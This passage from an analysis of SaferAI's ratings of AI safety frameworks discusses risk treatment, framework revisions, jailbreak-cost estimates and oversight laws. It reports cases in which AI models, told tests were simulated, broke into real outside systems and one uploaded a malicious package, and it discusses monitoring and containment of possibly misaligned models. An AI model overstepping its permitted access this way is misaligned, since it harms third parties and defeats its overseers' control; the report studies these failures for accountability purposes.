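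That objection has limited force for risk treatment. Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the leading developers, and at least one of these five earned or shared the top mark on 18 of the 21 treatment criteria. Amazon earned the top mark on two of the other three, both about containment. The third is outside review of capability tests, where G42 and Magic, a small developer of coding models, led with only 25%. A more serious problem is that a company that matched the top mark on every criterion would still lose more than 40% of the available marks. Copying other companies would do little for assurance in particular, where it could raise a company's score to at most 38%.

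### Revisions in 2025 and grades from 2026

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them, and both lost marks for treatment.

In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework that committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards. The final version, in August, said only that xAI "may" give qualified outside teams unredacted copies of its publications. This change lowered xAI's marks for outside verification of deployment measures and outside replication of safeguard tests, both of which are now zero. If xAI had kept commitments that earned 25% on each, its treatment score would be about 7.5% instead of 5%. The final version also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft. By then, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

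Google DeepMind's mark for monitoring its mitigations fell to 50% because of two changes in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. Version 2.0 listed what the company would examine after release: attempts at misuse, continued testing of its safeguards, statistics from its monitoring and updated threat models. Version 3.0 replaced the list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". The company also changed its statement that its safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models to say that it "may be updated". A drop from 75% to 50% on this criterion would take two points off the treatment score. Still, no other company has a higher mark on it.

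Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can weaken its public wording while improving its internal practices, or because it has learned that an earlier commitment was a mistake. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless the company explains the change. Anthropic explained version 3 of its policy at length when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. That change would not in itself affect Anthropic's treatment score, because a promise to pause counts under another dimension.

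The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It assesses safety frameworks on the same four dimensions as SaferAI, including risk treatment, but its seven reviewers give one grade for all four together. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, which is the same order as in SaferAI's treatment scores. This supports the treatment scores only loosely, because the grades also cover the other three dimensions and reviewers could weigh the evidence as they saw fit.

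## Does a high score mean that the risk is under control?

A treatment score measures what a company has promised in writing. SaferAI's raters did not check whether companies keep their promises or whether the promised measures work, and the risk is under control only if both are true. No company scored above 41%, so the practical question for now is whether companies with higher scores protect the public better than those with lower scores.

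### Objections and SaferAI's replies

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more than it publishes, or less. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. But they argue that companies ought to publicly document the practices the criteria cover, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but in their view frameworks exist to create that kind of accountability.

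This is a good defence of low scores, but not of high ones. Ratings may even make high scores less reliable, because a company can raise its score by writing promises it doesn't plan to keep. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and say that outsiders can't identify such a company without independent audits.

A company can also keep a promise that was badly designed. It might set a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or hire an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method can't detect either problem, which would require internal documents and data on how well mitigations perform. Their scale obscures this limit by defining a score of 90% to mean that implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature", which nobody can tell from a policy document. Amazon's 90% for defining its security measures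 reflects how thoroughly it described them and doesn't measure whether its staff follow them.

Scoring also takes judgement, since the line between a subject that a framework "partially" addresses (25%) and one that it "moderately" addresses (50%) isn't sharp. SaferAI addresses this with a second round of review and by publishing its reasoning, but the reviewers started from a colleague's marks, which is a weaker check than scoring the frameworks independently. Moving a company from 25% to 50% for defining its deployment measures adds 2.6 points to its treatment score, and Microsoft leads Google DeepMind by only one point. The study also gives G42's governance score as 38% in one place and 42% in another. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, although disagreements of this kind couldn't explain the gap between Anthropic's 41% and xAI's 5%.

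SaferAI's criteria are its own. Three of the study's six authors, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also co-wrote the framework behind them, and the team set the weights according to what it thought mattered. Stelling and colleagues reply that the framework draws on established risk management, and that many criteria match practices with broad support in a 2023 survey of experts. This supports the choice of topics more than the weights, which can change the ranking. If the treatment score left out monitoring, Amazon would come first and Anthropic third.

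The most awkward case is G42, because SaferAI helped write its framework and then ranked it third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this but offer no specific defence, and everyone who reviewed the marks was an author of the study. Even without favouritism, a framework written with help from the people who designed the test should do well on it. The effect on risk treatment looks small, since G42 came fifth there, with 2% for assurance. Its best marks were mostly in governance, including 90% each for its risk committee and its external audits. Still, SaferAI should have asked an outsider to mark G42.

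### The case for flexible commitments

SaferAI gives lower marks for promises that leave a company room to decide later. Anthropic argued for such room in February 2026, when it released version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI's scores are for version 2.2.

Version 2.2 tied capability levels to required safeguards and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put them in place. Version 3 separates the safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time longer studies ended. Anthropic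 also argued that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's reasons. The company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a very costly safeguard or a pause. They also point out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors failed to match them, so the promise to pause was never as firm as many people thought. They first reacted negatively to version 3, but came to prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

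In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the overall level of risk and why the company is going ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are not binding.

Critics doubt this is a fair exchange. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund themselves worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will loosen their promises without publishing more in return. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic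 has significantly redacted the report.

Anthropic has already changed its flexible goals. By July 2026, it had recorded its doubts that isolated networks, one of its security goals, would be feasible within one to two years. It had also dropped a 90-day deadline for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It now says the public text will match the latest version used in training. But Anthropic logs and explains these changes, which is what Stelling and colleagues wanted from xAI and Google DeepMind.

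Version 3 would probably score slightly lower for risk treatment. Anthropic had promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models able to automate AI research, which probably helped it earn 25% for its assurance plans. Version 3 only recommends that the industry make a similar argument, though the roadmap's goals might win back some marks. The Risk Reports would add almost nothing, because Anthropic already had 90% on the criterion for sharing results, and full marks there would raise its treatment score by only 0.4 points. SaferAI's weights thus give more credit for a promise about future safeguards than for regular reports on present ones, though an outsider may learn more from the reports about whether the risk is under control today.

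### A second opinion from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades follow the same order as SaferAI's treatment scores, but only the grading was independent. SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the underlying evidence.

SaferAI's overall scores put Meta's framework just ahead of Google DeepMind's, while the Future of Life Institute prefers Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments. Other scorecards also count research and model cards. Meta commits in more detail to modelling risks and to monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind more often says what it "may" do.

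The Future of Life Institute's index also differs from SaferAI's ratings in timing and evidence. Its reviewers saw the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had revised in April 2026, and they considered evidence beyond the documents. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, a D-, partly because both have dedicated safety teams. But the institute says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Its index therefore can't be used to check SaferAI's containment scores.

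### Deployment scores and jailbreak tests

Tests of the models themselves are better evidence of how well safeguards work in practice. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

| Model | Developer's deployment score | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
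|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, 40% | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, 40% | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind, 40% | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI, 19% | $58 for all fields tested; $24 for hacking alone |

Three companies scored 40%, but the safeguards on one company's model, Gemini, were far weaker than those on the other two companies' models. Equal scores therefore do not guarantee equal protection. This case doesn't show that a company with excellent commitments can have poor safeguards, because 40% is not a high score. Four models are also too few to show whether the scores generally predict how strong a company's safeguards are. The model with the weakest safeguards did come from the company with the lowest score, but that could be chance.

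The dates also differ, because SaferAI rated frameworks from 2025 and FAR.AI published its results in July 2026. By June 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks, but OpenAI and xAI had not. A fairer test would compare each model with the framework in force when it was released.

The tie is also less surprising because the marks for defining and proving deployment measures don't depend on how hard the safeguards are to break. SaferAI asks for a numerical target under risk analysis and evaluation, and no company scored above 10% there for setting one on deployment. If Google DeepMind had promised that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $10,000 to find, FAR.AI's result would have shown that it missed that target.

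FAR.AI cautions that its strong results do not guarantee safety, and that a skilled attacker could probably find many more ways past the safeguards. For example, the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after a fix. FAR.AI published its results four weeks later and may have tested only the fixed version.

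### Would the containment criteria have caught the 2026 break-ins?

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Testers had told the models that the test environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

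SaferAI's containment criteria would probably not have caught the problem at Anthropic. The ratings treat containment mainly as protection against theft, and nobody stole any weights in these cases. Stelling and colleagues list network isolation as an example of containment, but a company could describe isolated storage for its weights in detail without mentioning its test environments.

Even if a criterion covered how a company confines its agents, it could miss a configuration error, because the written plan for an isolated test environment would be the same whether or not someone had set it up correctly. The criteria for continuous checks on mitigations and for outside verification have the best chance of catching such an error, provided that companies apply them to test environments. Annual checks would be too infrequent. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, version 2.2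 of Anthropic's policy required the company to revisit and re-approve its safeguards at least once a year.

OpenAI's response to a problem of its own suggests what a better criterion could require, and an outside auditor could check all of it. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. The company also says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

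The break-ins were also a failure of assurance. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. SaferAI had given all three companies low assurance scores, but nearly every other company also scored low, so the scores were little help in predicting which companies would have problems. The incidents can't be used to rank the companies either, because companies that test and disclose more will report more break-ins.

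### Assurance under outside review

METR examined Anthropic's assurance more closely in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

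METR therefore relied mostly on an inability argument. This fits SaferAI's low assurance score for Anthropic, although METR examined a later period and more than the framework.

The review is more critical of Anthropic's monitoring, the part of treatment on which SaferAI rated it highest. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding only partly overlaps with SaferAI's score, because METR looked at how Anthropic watches for misaligned behaviour, while the score mostly covers capability tests and checks on mitigations. Still, a rating based on documents can't reveal this kind of gap. METR found it by reviewing a Risk Report, which is a point in favour of version 3.

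OpenAI announced in November that it had introduced safety cases. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI's outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, a gap that the first review could close. If OpenAI writes these rules into its framework, its assurance score of 30% should rise. But adopting safety cases is little evidence of how strong they will be. METR's review shows that outsiders can agree with a company's conclusion and still find its evidence inadequate.

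### What the law requires

According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a framework that describes in detail how they apply mitigations, and to implement and comply with it. The EU's code of practice goes further by committing its signatories to mitigations, including protection against insiders, that keep systemic risks acceptable throughout a model's life.

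| Law | Duty on mitigations | How a gap could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | Keep systemic risks acceptable | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| California SB 53, in force | Publish a framework and comply with it | Incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protections |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Incident reports within 72 hours |
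| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The reporting deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the audit requirement from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Under the state laws, a company that doesn't follow its own framework commits a violation. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. The threat of penalties gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company can hardly break a statement that it "may" do something. Companies can also put their legal commitments in a separate document, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework. SaferAI rated Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

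Incident reports reveal a gap only after something has gone wrong. The Illinois audits could reveal one earlier, but if auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, companies with vague frameworks will pass most easily.

The European Commission has the most direct power, because it can test whether a company's safeguards work, regardless of what the company has written about them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The break-ins may be an early case for these powers. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters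 (December 2026). However, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers the tests involved, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).
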